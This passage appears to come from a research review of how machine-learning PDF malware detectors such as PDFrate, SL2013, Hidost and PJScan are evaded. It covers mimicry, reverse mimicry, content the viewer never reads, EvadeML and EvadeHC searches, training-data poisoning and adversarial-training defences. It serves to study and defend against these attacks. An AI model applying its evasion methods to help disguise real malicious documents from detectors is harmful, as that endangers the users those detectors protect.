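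The difference in dates between the benign and malicious files mattered little for SL2013. The benign documents from Google covered February 2007 to July 2012, but the malicious files in the main laboratory test all came from March 2012, so a classifier could have used traces of old software as evidence that a file was benign. However, Šrndić and Laskov ran a second test with benign files that VirusTotal received on the same days as the malicious ones, and it had only 17 more false positives and about the same detection rate.

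Near-copies are probably a more serious problem. At least half of the malicious files in Liu and Nicholas's data had exactly ten leaves (the lower and upper quartiles were both 10), which suggests that many came from the same few tools. A model can score very well in cross-validation by learning the output of those tools. The benign class also lost far more of its difficult documents, because the parsing library failed on 18% of the benign files but only 1.5% of the malicious ones.

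Researchers were thus still using Contagio a decade after PDFrate. CIC-Evasive-PDFMal2022 was meant to be harder, but Uddaula and colleagues separated its classes almost as well with a few simple features, above all the two JavaScript keywords. This repeats part of the older pattern, but it does not show whether the malicious files in the newer collection are also unusually small, or whether the way the collection was built introduced new differences between the classes. Comparing the sizes and object counts of the two classes would help answer this.

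### JavaScript, missing metadata and mismatched streams

The scheme's four reasons apply to a property in a particular attack, and the same property can fall under different reasons in different files.

JavaScript is the clearest example of a feature that only some attacks need. It is necessary in attacks on Adobe's own JavaScript functions, convenient but not necessary in attacks that use a script only to fill memory, and absent from attacks such as the font exploits. An attack that needs one script does not need three `/JS` markers, so the exact value of `count_js` can be incidental even when the presence of JavaScript is not.

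The sources give different reasons for the missing metadata in malicious PDFs. Šrndić and Laskov say attackers leave it out to keep files small. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Liang Tong and colleagues attribute features such as a missing author to the attacker's "laziness". Laziness is the more plausible explanation for most files, because an author's name takes up a few dozen bytes and even the smallest malicious files ran to a few thousand. A few attacks did need metadata, however, because the one-line scripts that PJScan missed could not work without the metadata entry that held their code.

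The mismatched stream markers are harder to explain, and Smutz and Stavrou don't say why `count_stream_diff` ranked so high. A carelessly written program may have produced the files, and its author never had to fix the errors because Adobe Reader tolerated them. Some attackers may also have damaged their files on purpose to avoid detection by confusing parsers such as PJScan's. Under either explanation the feature is incidental, because the exploit would still work in an undamaged file.

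### Testing which features an attack needs

Tong and colleagues replaced this kind of reasoning with an experiment. They removed parts of malicious PDFs and observed whether the attack still worked. Their judge was Cuckoo, a sandbox that opens a file and looks for signs of known malicious behaviour. For each malicious file, they proceeded as follows:

1. They deleted the objects at one structural path, reassembled the file and opened it in the sandbox. If the malicious behaviour still appeared, the path was not conserved. If it disappeared, the path became a candidate. They repeated this for every path.
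2. They replaced the objects at each candidate path with objects from a benign PDF and tested the file again. If the malicious behaviour returned, the attack needed something at that path but not the original content, and they dropped the candidate.
3. They combined the results for all the files into one list. They dropped a path, along with the paths that depended on it, if the number of files that did not need it was at least three times the number that did.

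To apply the result to Hidost, they converted the paths with its merging rules. For PDFrate, they first made all the features binary, so that any value other than zero became 1. They then deleted each conserved path from the malicious files and noted which PDFrate features changed from 1 to 0. The final lists were very short:

| Detector | Conserved features | Total features |
|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | `/Names`, `/Names/JavaScript`, `/Names/JavaScript/Names`, `/Names/JavaScript/Names/JS`, `/OpenAction`, `/OpenAction/JS`, `/OpenAction/S`, `/Pages` | 6,087 |
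| Hidost | The same, without `/OpenAction/S` | 961 |
| PDFrate (binary) | `count_javascript`, `count_js`, `count_page`, `count_box_other` | 135 |

Nearly everything on these lists concerns a script, the action that starts it, or the pages that a document must have. The lists do not include `count_font`, PDFrate's most important feature, `count_stream_diff`, or any of the metadata. Five of the ten malicious paths that Šrndić and Laskov published are on the SL2013 list.

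A conserved feature is not necessarily a good sign of malware. `/Pages` is conserved because the tested attacks failed without it, but ordinary documents have pages too. Tong and colleagues trained a sparse linear model, which keeps only the features most useful for separating the classes, to see how many of those features were conserved. When they limited it to eight SL2013 features, it included only three of the eight conserved ones. It needed 510 features to include all eight. For the binary PDFrate, a model with four features included one conserved feature, and it needed 83 of the 135 features to include them all.

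Conserved features alone also make a weak detector. Tong and colleagues tested a classifier that used only SL2013's eight conserved features on an ordinary Contagio test set. With its false positive rate set to 4%, it missed 11% of the malicious files. A rule that flagged every file with JavaScript also wrongly flagged 4% of the benign files, and it missed the 14% of malicious files that had no script. On Smutz and Stavrou's university traffic, a 4% false positive rate would mean almost 4,000 false alarms, compared with PDFrate's 243. The very low error rates of these detectors therefore depended heavily on incidental features.

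The lists are less certain than they look, partly because they come from a narrow set of malicious files. Tong and colleagues took these files from a set of 500 that an earlier study had selected because they worked reliably in the sandbox. Šrndić points out that each of the 500 files exploits one of two vulnerabilities, CVE-2007-5659 and CVE-2009-0927, in a single version of Adobe's viewer. Both vulnerabilities are in JavaScript functions, so every attack in the set needed a script. A set with font or Flash exploits would have produced different lists, and `/AcroForm/XFA` might have qualified if some of the scripts had been in XFA forms.

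The rule for combining results across files is also lenient. A path stays on the list if it is necessary in more than a quarter of the files that contain it, so it can count as conserved even if most of the tested attacks would still work without it.

The entry `count_box_other` is probably a by-product of the method. It counts page boxes with a non-standard size, and no attack on a JavaScript function should depend on page size. But deleting the pages also deletes their boxes, so the feature falls to zero in the same step that breaks the attack. Tong and colleagues did not test changing the size of the pages without deleting them.

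Finally, their definition covers only what they call "unilateral" changes, in which an attacker alters one feature and no others. Deleting `/OpenAction/JS` from a file that starts its script there will disable the attack, but the attack can still work if the script is moved to another place where the viewer will run it, which changes several features at once.

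## Which features an attacker can change

An attacker can sometimes get around a feature that the attack needs more easily than one it doesn't. Most exploits don't depend on the position of a form marker as a share of the file's length, but an attacker cannot set that position without moving or resizing something else. An attack on one of Adobe's JavaScript functions does need its script, but the attacker can leave the script in place and add so many fonts, pages and images that the classifier labels the file benign.

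Whether an attacker can change a feature while the file still works is called its controllability. There are four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example from PDFrate |
|---|---|---|
| Free change | The attacker can raise or lower the value | Number of capital letters in the author's name |
| Increase only | The attacker can add to the value but not reduce it | Number of `/Font` markers |
| Tied to other features | The value follows from other properties of the file | Length of the author's name |
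| No change without breaking the file | Any other value disables the attack | Presence of a script, if the exploit is a script |

The last class usually applies to only part of a feature's range, such as a `count_js` of zero, so an attacker may still be able to control a conserved feature in one direction.

A feature's class also depends on the attacker's tools and on how the detector reads the file. A better tool may be able to reduce a count that another tool can only increase.

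### PDFrate's features by class

Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, measured how much control an attacker has over PDFrate. They attacked the public online service, using Mimicus to change real malicious files. Of the 135 features they had reimplemented, Mimicus could freely change 35 and increase another 33. It could not set the remaining 67 directly. (PDFrate also has 67 unpublished features, which are a different set.)

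The appendix to Šrndić's dissertation names the 68 features that Mimicus could change. They are distributed across the feature groups as follows:

| Group | Features | Free change | Increase only | Not set directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata characters | 48 | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| Keyword counts | 23 | 0 | 22 | 1 |
| Positions | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Mismatches | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Dates | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
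| Images | 8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Page boxes | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Object and stream lengths | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Ratios | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| File size and PDF version | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 135 | 35 | 33 | 67 |

Nearly all the free features describe metadata. The increase-only features are counts, plus the file size.

An attacker may still be able to change the 67 features in the last column. Many are tied features, such as positions and ratios, which change whenever the file grows. Šrndić and Laskov did not modify the others because doing so would have taken more programming and might have damaged the exploit. They did not show that any of the 67 was impossible to change, so the study gives no count for the fourth class.

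Mimicus could directly change only five of the ten most important features in Šrndić and Laskov's copy of PDFrate: the counts of fonts, objects, end-of-object markers and the two JavaScript keywords. It could only increase these counts. This was no obstacle for fonts, because benign files tend to have more of them, but Mimicus could not hide the JavaScript keywords.

### Content that the viewer never reads

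The attack exploited the fact that PDFrate searches the whole raw file, while a PDF viewer reads only the objects it needs. A file can therefore contain text that PDFrate counts but the viewer never interprets.

Suppose that a file *z* consists of a part *r* that the viewer reads and a part *u* that it does not. A keyword count is then the sum of two counts:

count(*z*) = count(*r*) + count(*u*)

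The displayed document and the exploit depend only on *r*, so an attacker can change *u* to raise the count as far as they like without affecting either. They cannot lower the count, because *u* cannot contain fewer than zero keywords. The counts are therefore increase-only features.

PDFrate treats metadata differently. If a file has two author entries, the character counts generally describe only one of them, not their total. An attacker can therefore add an entry that the viewer ignores and have PDFrate count it instead of the real one. The added entry can be longer or shorter than the real one, so the attacker can freely raise or lower these features.

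Leaving *r* untouched also kept the attack from breaking the exploit. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that Adobe Reader and another viewer, Evince, behaved as expected. They also submitted every malicious file to Wepawet before and after the changes, and the results showed that all the exploits still worked.

This mismatch is easy to fix. Šrndić and Laskov concede that the added content is trivial to detect for anyone who knows what to look for, and Maiorca and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that a detector can defeat the method by reading files the way Adobe Reader does. The mismatch made the attack simple and reliable, but fixing it would not make the counts trustworthy, because an attacker can change many of the same features by adding real pages that the viewer does read. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* notes that inserting pages from a benign document can raise PDFrate's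 page count as high as the largest integer the program can store, and raises many other counts with it.

### What happens when features are tied together

An attack algorithm works with feature vectors, but an attacker needs a file. Turning the desired vector back into a file is difficult because many features depend on one another. Šrndić and Laskov illustrate this with the malicious file of 2,726 bytes described earlier:

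| Feature | Original file | Value the algorithm wanted | Value in the changed file |
|---|---|---|---|
| `count_font` | 0 | 86 | 86 |
| `count_page` | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| `count_javascript` | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| `author_len` | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| `count_image_total` | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Position of the first form marker | 0.0704 | 0.0704 | 0.0072 |
| File size in bytes | 2,726 | −426,760 | 26,782 |

Mimicus brought the font and page counts to their targets because it only had to add markers, but it could not reduce the JavaScript count, which stayed at three.

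The algorithm also produced impossible combinations of feature values. It set the length of an author's name to zero, but gave the name two lower-case letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters, which add up to 11. It set the total number of images to zero, but the counts for the separate size classes added up to 11. It also produced a negative file size.

The form marker stayed about 192 bytes from the start, but the file became almost ten times as long, so the marker's relative position fell from 0.0704 to 0.0072. Across the 100 files in the experiment, Mimicus caused almost as many indirect changes of this kind as direct ones.

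Tests that change only feature vectors can therefore misrepresent what an attacker can do. Smutz and Stavrou simulated an attack by giving PDFrate's top features random values typical of benign files. When Šrndić and Laskov repeated this attack on feature vectors, it severely reduced accuracy. When they tried to produce real files with the same values, only the first one or two changes had a noticeable effect. The attack needed precise control over a few important features, half of which Mimicus could not set.

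### How far PDFrate's scores fell

The more successful attacks changed many features at once and did not need every value to be exact. Šrndić and Laskov used two methods, mimicry and gradient descent. For mimicry, they tried to copy the feature values of 30 different benign files, one for each version of a malicious file, and kept the version that a classifier on their own computer scored lowest. For gradient descent, they adjusted the values step by step in the direction that lowered the score, while keeping them close to those of real benign files.

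Gradient descent does not work directly on a random forest, because the score changes only when a feature value crosses a threshold in one of the trees. Šrndić and Laskov therefore trained a support vector machine as a substitute, attacked it, and submitted the resulting files to PDFrate.

They started with 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own Contagio training set. All but three had a score of 100%. The median scores after the attacks depended on what the attacker knew:

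- An attacker who knew only the features could reduce the median to about 42% with mimicry and 34% with gradient descent.
- One who also knew the learning algorithm, but not the training files, got 37% with mimicry.
- One who knew the training files but not the algorithm got 29% with gradient descent.
- With both, mimicry reduced the median to 28%.

Šrndić summarises the result as a fall in the average score from almost 100% to between 28% and 33%. These figures are medians and exclude the less successful attacks. In every case except mimicry by an attacker who knew only the features, at least three quarters of the files scored below 50%, so PDFrate would have labelled them benign at the usual threshold.

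Lowering the threshold would catch more of these files but also flag more benign ones. Against the strongest attack, the false positive rate rose to 7% on a test set of 1,051 benign files. At that rate, Smutz and Stavrou's university traffic would have produced about 7,000 false alarms instead of 243.

Knowing the features helped the attacker most. The attacker without the training files had to train a substitute support vector machine on other files from Google and VirusTotal, and it was only 61% accurate on the Contagio files. It classified more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files as benign before the attacker changed them. Even so, gradient descent against this substitute reduced PDFrate's median score to 34%, only six percentage points above the best result. Typical benign feature values were evidently similar enough in both collections that moving towards them worked with either.

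The study is limited to one model, which nobody was retraining, and 100 attack files. The choice of files probably made the attack harder, though, because PDFrate had learned from the original versions. Also, Šrndić and Laskov could affect the 67 unpublished features only through side effects.

The malicious files kept the features that revealed the attack, because their scripts remained and the JavaScript counts could not go down. Their scores fell because their other features now resembled those of ordinary documents, and PDFrate had learned to associate such features with harmless files.

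### Structural paths: less mismatch, but room for additions

SL2013 and Hidost follow references from the Catalog, so text that cannot be reached this way does not affect their features. This removes the mismatch that made the attack on PDFrate simple. Other differences between parsers and viewers remain. Poppler, for example, could not open files with certain recent types of encryption, even when the password was empty. Šrndić reports that Carmony and colleagues combined several such differences in one malicious PDF that evaded every parser they tested.

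An attacker can still connect benign content to the object tree, but this can only change SL2013's binary features from 0 to 1. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* uses this property to bound an attacker's changes. In its dataset, inserting any content under `/Pages` could change at most 1,195 features. PDFrate's counts have no comparable limit.

Even with a limit of 1,195 features, an attacker can substantially change a file's similarity to known examples. Suppose an attacker adds 300 selected paths that are common in benign files but absent from known malicious ones. Under SL2013's kernel, with γ at 0.0025, the added paths multiply the file's similarity to each malicious example without them by exp(−0.0025 × 300), or about 0.47. They multiply its similarity to a benign example that has all 300 paths by exp(0.75), or about 2.1.

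The path `/OpenAction/JS` has much less effect on similarity. If two files differ only in that path, their similarity is exp(−0.0025), or 0.9975. The kernel gives every path the same weight, so a path the attack needs counts no more than one that describes a font.

In a corrected version of the designers' mimicry test, copying all the paths of one very benign file into the malicious files reduced SL2013's accuracy to 50%. Šrndić calls this a complete defeat, but notes that the test changed only feature vectors and assumed the worst case. In a real file, the exploit would also have to keep working.

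Reducing a path's value from 1 to 0 is riskier, because the attacker has to remove or replace part of the document, but it is sometimes possible. Weilin Xu and co-workers wrote a program that inserts, deletes and replaces objects, then checks in a sandbox whether the attack still works. Maiorca and colleagues take its success as evidence that an attacker can remove some structural features without harming the attack. In files where this works, the removable paths count as free features. Accurate parsing does not prevent these changes from evading the detector, just as it does not help with content at paths too rare to have a feature.

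An attacker can also change Hidost's numerical features. Hidost uses the median of all the values at a path, so adding values can raise or lower the median. This is especially easy in a sparse malicious document. If the document has one page, its `/MediaBox` path has only four values, so the boxes of a few added pages would largely determine the median. No published test shows how much this would help an attacker.

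### Token sequences: moving the program out of reach

Adding pages, fonts or metadata has no effect on PJScan's features. To change them, an attacker has to change the visible code.

An attacker can fairly easily change the token sequences that PJScan uses, because the visible part of the JavaScript can be just a short call that runs code stored elsewhere, as in the 11 near-identical attacks that PJScan missed. Almost all of the attack's 4-grams then disappear from the feature vector, but the program still runs in full, so token sequences are not conserved features.

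The attacker has to leave some visible code to start the hidden program, which would help a detector that had learned to recognise the calls that do this. But because PJScan learned only from malicious files, an attacker can evade it with a script that looks unlike the known malicious ones, even if it doesn't resemble a benign script.

### Reverse mimicry: a malicious payload in a benign document

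Ordinary mimicry makes a malicious file look benign. Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013), in *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*, introduced the opposite method, reverse mimicry. It adds malicious content to a file that the detector already classifies as benign, while changing the file's structure as little as possible. The attacker needs such a file but doesn't need to know the detector's features or training data.

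Most of PDFrate's and SL2013's features describe the whole document, so when an attacker inserts a script into a benign document, the feature values still come mainly from the benign content. If the script added three selected paths, the document's similarity to the original under SL2013's kernel would be exp(−0.0075), or about 0.993. PDFrate's JavaScript counts would rise slightly, but the document would keep its fonts, pages, pictures and author, which an attacker using ordinary mimicry has to imitate.

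The attack has three variants, whose payloads are a script, an executable program, and a second PDF that opens automatically. The second PDF can contain another, so the attack may be nested several layers deep.

In the 2013 tests, all three variants evaded PDFrate. Šrndić and Laskov describe those tests as small. Maiorca and colleagues summarise a larger comparison by Maiorca and Biggio, with 500 files for each variant. It included PJScan, the online version of PDFrate, Hidost and Slayer NEO. All except PDFrate learned from the same collection of more than 20,000 files. Three of the systems each did well on a different variant:

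| System | What its features describe | Payload it detected well |
|---|---|---|
| PJScan | The extracted scripts | JavaScript |
| PDFrate | The whole raw file | Executable program |
| Slayer NEO | The document, with embedded PDFs analysed separately | PDF |

No system, including Hidost, reliably detected all three variants.

Ignoring the host document helped PJScan only when the payload was a script. Slayer NEO detected every embedded PDF because it extracted each one and analysed it separately, so the host did not determine its features. It still missed more than 30% of the files with embedded scripts or programs.

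PDFrate's success with executable programs is harder to explain, because the same variant had evaded it in 2013. The difference may come from the choice of host documents or from changes to the online service. The researchers added the programs through incremental updates, which leave extra trailers and end-of-file markers for a raw-file search to count, but this alone doesn't explain the difference because the 2013 files were made the same way.

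Šrndić never tested SL2013 on reverse mimicry. He suggested that an inserted script might still reveal that a file is malicious, because paths related to JavaScript are so common in malicious files. This is more plausible for a decision tree, which can act on a single path, than for a kernel that gives all paths the same weight. It would not help if the attacker inserted a malicious program or PDF instead, because SL2013 does not examine the structure of the inserted file.

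### Manipulating PJScan's training data

An attacker can also leave the malicious file unchanged and change what the detector learns. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds wrongly labelled files to the training set. In PJScan, these files move the centre of the sphere away from the real attacks.

Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang demonstrated in 2015 that polluting PJScan's training set lowers its accuracy. According to Šrndić, accuracy in their experiment fell from 81.5% to 69.3% when 21.8% of the training set was polluted, and to 46.2% at 28.2%. The experiment used only 65 malicious PDFs, and an attacker would rarely control more than a fifth of a large training set. Smaller amounts of pollution may do much less damage.

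Cao and Yang also developed a method they called machine unlearning, which removes the influence of selected training files from a trained model. Adding it to PJScan took 30 lines of code and restored the original accuracy. The operator still has to identify the polluted files first.

PDFrate's website may have been open to the same kind of attack. One of its three models learned from files that users submitted and rated, so an attacker could have uploaded malicious PDFs and rated them benign. Maiorca and colleagues describe this risk but cite no case of anyone trying it.

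## Were the designers' arguments for robustness sound?

PDFrate's designers argued that its large number of features would make it hard to evade. SL2013's designers made the same claim based on the difficulty of removing malicious content, combined with a nonlinear classifier, and PJScan's based it on the traces that disguised code leaves in the token sequence. The designers of PDFrate and SL2013 tested their arguments in their papers, but Smutz and Stavrou noted that PJScan's designers had published no robustness analysis.

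### PDFrate's redundant features

The argument for PDFrate has three premises:

- Malicious documents differ from benign ones in many features.
- An attacker who knows the detector can imitate benign values for only a few of them.
- The classifier can still recognise the file from the other features.

Smutz and Stavrou concluded that PDFrate was "resilient against mimicry attacks even with knowledge of the document features", the classification method and the training set.

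Their evidence came from simulations on the Contagio training files. They took the six most important features and replaced the malicious files' values with random numbers. These came from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the benign files. The right-hand column of this table gives the errors from the removal test described earlier, in which they retrained the forest without the same features. Each row adds one feature to those above it:

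| Feature | Error when malicious files imitate benign values | Error when the forest is trained without the features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| `count_font` | 12.26% | 0.21% |
| `count_javascript` | 17.04% | 0.28% |
| `count_stream_diff` | 20.01% | 0.28% |
| `count_js` | 20.07% | 0.29% |
| `pos_box_max` | 22.18% | 0.29% |
| `image_totalpx` | 22.30% | 0.29% |

The right-hand column supports the premise that many features separate the classes. The left-hand column shows that this did not protect PDFrate when an attacker imitated a few of them. The error rates understate the failure because half the files were benign and unaltered. If the error rate covers both classes, PDFrate missed about 24% of the malicious files when the attacker imitated only `count_font`, and almost 45% when the attacker imitated all six features.

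Both columns can be right because only the removal test involved retraining. Suppose the number of fonts and the number of pages each separated the two classes perfectly, and half the trees tested only the font count while the other half tested only the page count. An attacker who imitated a benign font count would change half of the votes. If the designers had removed the font count before training, every tree would have tested the page count and the forest would have made no errors. The page count is equally informative in both cases, but half the trees in the original forest don't use it.

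Real trees have the same weakness. For each file, a tree tests only the features on one path from its root to a verdict. If nearly all training files with many fonts are benign, a tree may label such a file benign soon after testing the font count, without testing the features that would have revealed the attack.

The random choice of features at each branching point is only a partial safeguard. The chance that `count_font` is a candidate at any one point is about 21%, but on a path with five tests, the chance that it is a candidate at least once is

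1 − (159/202)⁵ ≈ 0.70

A feature this strong will often win when it is a candidate, so many trees can depend on it.

Smutz and Stavrou also pointed out that, on real files, PDFrate had caught malicious documents containing large amounts of ordinary content and had worked on university traffic with training files that were months older. These are good signs, but they are weak evidence that PDFrate can withstand attackers who try to imitate the feature values of benign files, because the attackers behind those documents had no reason to do so.

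### Altering part of the training data

To counter imitation, Smutz and Stavrou gave some of the malicious training files the same kind of random benign values that the simulated attacker would use, and kept the label "malicious". A tree trained on these files could no longer classify a file as harmless from its font count alone and had to test other features as well.

| Malicious training files altered | Error on original files | Error on files that imitate benign values |
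|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.14% | 26.12% |
| 0.05% | 0.14% | 14.11% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 9.19% |
| 0.5% | 0.15% | 1.80% |
| 1% | 0.16% | 1.13% |
| 10% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| 100% | 2.06% | 0.12% |

(The starting error of 26.12% is higher than the 22.30% in the other test, although the attack appears to be the same. The paper does not explain the difference.)

Altering 1% of the files removed almost all of the damage and added only about two errors per 10,000 original files. If the percentages refer to the malicious files used in each round of cross-validation, 1% is about 45 files. Altering just two or three files cut the error nearly in half. This fits the explanation that the features already contained the necessary information, but the original training data did not lead the forest to use it. Altering every malicious file was too much, because the forest then had no examples of unaltered attacks.

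However, the result does not justify the claim about an attacker who knows the training set. The simulated attacker imitated the same six features as the altered training files, and in the same way. An attacker with access to those files could see which features the designers had protected and imitate others.

The test also altered feature values rather than files. Smutz and Stavrou acknowledge that the resulting values may be "inconsistent or illogical". For example, a normal distribution can produce a negative number of fonts. The remedy may therefore have appeared to work partly because the trees learned to recognise impossible values.

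Šrndić later tested the remedy against real files. He trained a copy of PDFrate with the same kind of altered examples, then attacked it with the mimicry method from the 2014 case study, which copies many feature values from a real benign document. The altered training data gave no protection, and detection accuracy on the attack files fell below 10%. When he instead used his own mimicry method to alter the training data, the classifier resisted that method. The remedy worked when the defender had anticipated the attack, but Šrndić considers it unrealistic to expect defenders to do so.

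Smutz and Stavrou later reproduced the case study's attacks and proposed a different defence, which Šrndić describes. The defence treats disagreement among the trees as a warning. A file counts as benign if less than 25% of the votes are for "malicious", malicious if more than 75% are, and uncertain if the share is in between. The attack files had median scores of 28% to 42%, so most fell into the uncertain range. Only 7% passed as benign when the attacker did not have the training files, compared with 10% when the attacker had them and 33% when the attacker also knew the learning algorithm.

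This defence makes better use of redundancy, because a file that imitates some benign features but not others tends to split the trees' votes. But it left about 1.6% of benign files uncertain in Smutz and Stavrou's test, and a similar rate on their earlier university traffic would leave about 1,600 benign files that need a closer look. Šrndić expects the share to grow as new PDF software changes what ordinary documents look like. The defence also leaves little margin, since an attack that already lowers the median score to 28% needs only a small improvement to get most files below 25%.

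### SL2013 and the cost of adding content

Šrndić and Laskov assumed a stronger attacker than most designers do, one who knows the features and the trained model. They argued that such an attacker can add benign content to a malicious PDF but cannot safely remove anything, and that the right classifier resists additions. They admitted that they could not verify that attackers are limited to additions, although adding content is intuitively much easier than changing a document's existing structure without breaking the exploit.

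Šrndić and Laskov found that some classifiers do not resist additions at all. A decision tree classifies a file through a short series of tests, so adding a single path can make a malicious file appear benign. They confirmed this with a real malicious PDF and advised against using decision trees for security. They wrote that random forests would make the attacker's search harder but had the same underlying problem. Hidost nevertheless uses a random forest, which improved detection of ordinary malware.

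A linear support vector machine fails for a reason that a short derivation makes clear. Its score is

*y*(*x*) = *w*·*x* − ρ

and a positive score means "malicious". Suppose that the features are counts and that feature *j* has a negative weight *w*ⱼ, so it indicates a benign file. If the attacker adds *n* occurrences of it and nothing else changes, the new score is

*y*′ = *y* + *n* *w*ⱼ = *y* − *n*|*w*ⱼ|

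This is negative when *n* > *y*/|*w*ⱼ|. For example, a file with a score of 1.5 and a feature with a weight of −0.2 give a limit of 7.5, so eight additions reverse the verdict. (The formula in the 2013 paper subtracts ρ again, although *y* already includes it.) No malicious feature can prevent this, however large its weight, because the attacker can always make more additions. Šrndić and Laskov verified the attack in practice.

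Binary features set a limit, because each path can lower the score only once. The attacker then needs a set of absent benign paths whose weights add up to more than the score:

Σ |*w*ⱼ| > *y*

If all the available benign paths together contribute less than *y*, adding them cannot change the verdict, so a linear classifier could in principle be safe from additions. But SL2013 has thousands of features, many of them absent from a sparse malicious file, and Šrndić and Laskov considered the need for several additions only a minor practical constraint.

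### One benign template

SL2013's actual classifier was a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel. An added path has no fixed weight in this model. It makes the file more similar to training examples that have the path and less similar to those that lack it, so its effect depends on everything else in the file. Finding the best set of additions is a nonconvex optimisation problem, so a step-by-step search can get stuck before reaching it. The attack that worked on the linear classifier failed against this one.

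Šrndić and Laskov therefore tried a cruder method. They trained the classifier on 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign files and tested it on the same numbers of other files. They intended to pick the benign test file that the classifier scored as most clearly benign and copy all its paths into the feature vectors of all 5,000 malicious test files. The number of malicious files the classifier missed rose from 28 to 30.

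They called this "the strongest conceivable mimicry attack" and gave its success rate as 0.025%, although two files in 5,000 is 0.04%. The same attack reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to about 50%, so they attributed the difference to the nonlinear kernel. They also hypothesized more broadly that robustness and explainability conflict, because the model that was hardest to interpret was also the hardest to evade.

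Even if the experiment had worked as described, testing one template could not have shown that the classifier resists additions in general, because an attacker might add any combination of benign content. A successful template would have disproved general resistance, but a failure shows only that this template doesn't work. The file that the classifier rates most benign on its own may also not be the best one to combine with a malicious file, because the classifier applies its kernel to the combination.

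The kernel also gives a reason to doubt the result. Suppose a malicious file has 99 paths and the benign template has 300 others, so the merged file has 399. Its similarity to the template is exp(−0.0025 × 99), or about 0.78, while its similarity to the original malicious file is exp(−0.0025 × 300), or about 0.47. The verdict also depends on many other training examples, but one would expect a shift this large toward the benign template to cause more than two additional misses in 5,000.

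When Šrndić tried to reproduce the experiment for his dissertation, he found that the code had mistakenly used the most benign-looking file from the malicious set as the template. The test had therefore merged malicious files with another malicious file, and the classifier had flagged the results. With a template from the benign set, accuracy fell to 50%. If that figure covers both halves of a balanced test set, nearly every malicious file evaded detection.

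Šrndić withdrew the published result and took the corrected one as evidence against SL2013's robustness. He added that other researchers would probably have found the mistake soon if he and Laskov had released the code. The correction also removes the main support for the hypothesis about explainability, because the nonlinear classifier did no better than the linear one in the corrected result.

The nonlinear kernel makes the best additions hard to calculate, but an attacker does not need them and can copy a whole benign document without calculating any weights. The corrected experiment changed only feature vectors, but Šrndić and Laskov's original test had the same limitation, so the experiment is enough to refute the argument as they made it.

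### Attacks that also remove content

The assumption that attackers can only add content also failed. EvadeML, a program by Weilin Xu and co-workers, starts with a working attack and randomly inserts, deletes and replaces objects. It keeps the versions that still behave maliciously in a sandbox and get lower scores from the detector. According to Šrndić, it evaded SL2013 with all 500 malicious files tried, in about five minutes per file on one computer.

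Šrndić thought the result plausible but probably too favourable to the attack. The 500 files exploited only two vulnerabilities. The experimenters had also apparently given Hidost's merged paths to a model trained on SL2013's unmerged ones, so the model could use only part of its feature set. It had detected only 502 of the 1,384 unaltered candidate files.

Tong and colleagues later found and corrected a flaw of this kind. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, they report that EvadeML had used the wrong feature vectors, which exaggerated its success against SL2013. With the correct ones, it still evaded SL2013 with 84 of 100 test files.

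Hidost did even worse, missing 98 of the 100 files. This counts against Šrndić's expectation that merging equivalent paths would make evasion harder. However, Tong and colleagues used the merged paths as binary features with a support vector machine, not Hidost's numeric values and random forest, so they did not test the complete detector he designed.

These results also do not reveal how often deletions were necessary, since some of the successful files may have needed only additions.

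EvadeML relies on the detector's score to judge whether a change has helped, and its makers suggested that hiding the score would stop it. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017) showed that a yes-or-no verdict is enough. Its method, EvadeHC, makes random changes to a file and records how many it takes before the detector accepts the file and how many before the file loses its malicious behavior. EvadeHC uses the difference between the two numbers to judge whether the search is making progress.

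EvadeHC evaded both PDFrate and Hidost with all 500 files. Dang and colleagues also tested a stricter version of Hidost, lowering its threshold from 0 to −0.75 to flag more files, and allowed at most 2,500 queries to the detector. EvadeHC still succeeded with 62% of the files, compared with 8% for an unguided search that made random changes. A threshold below zero suggests a support vector machine, so the detector they called Hidost was probably SL2013 or a close relative. They used the same 500 files as EvadeML, so their results have the same narrow basis.

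An attacker can search by trial and error without understanding the features or solving an optimisation problem. The search needs many queries to the detector and a way to check that the attack still works, which took about 45 seconds per test in this study. An operator can therefore make evasion harder by limiting queries, but this protection comes from how the detector is deployed, not from its features or kernel.

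### Training against one attack or many

Tong and colleagues tested the idea behind Smutz and Stavrou's remedy on a much larger scale. They attacked each detector, added the successful attack files to the training set with the label "malicious", retrained it, and repeated the process. One version used EvadeML as the attack, and another used a simulated attack that changed feature values directly. A third used the simulated attack but did not let it alter the conserved features.

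This table gives the share of 100 malicious files with which EvadeML failed to evade each detector:

| Detector | Original | Trained against EvadeML | Trained against simulated changes | Same, with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFrate copy with numeric features | 2% | 96% | 100% | not tested |
| PDFrate copy with binary features | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

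Training detectors against EvadeML almost eliminated their weakness to it, and for SL2013 this caused little loss of accuracy on ordinary files. But most of the detectors trained this way had no resistance to MalGAN, which uses neural networks to choose which features to add. Its success rate was 100% in most cases. MalGAN worked on feature vectors and produced no actual PDFs, but it only added features, which Tong and colleagues considered feasible in real files. Šrndić likewise found for PDFrate that a defence against one attack may not help against another.

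Training on simulated attacks gave broader protection. When Tong and colleagues kept the conserved features fixed during training, the resulting detectors resisted MalGAN completely. This is probably because the simulation could alter all the other features in many combinations, so the model could not rely on any one benign-looking pattern.

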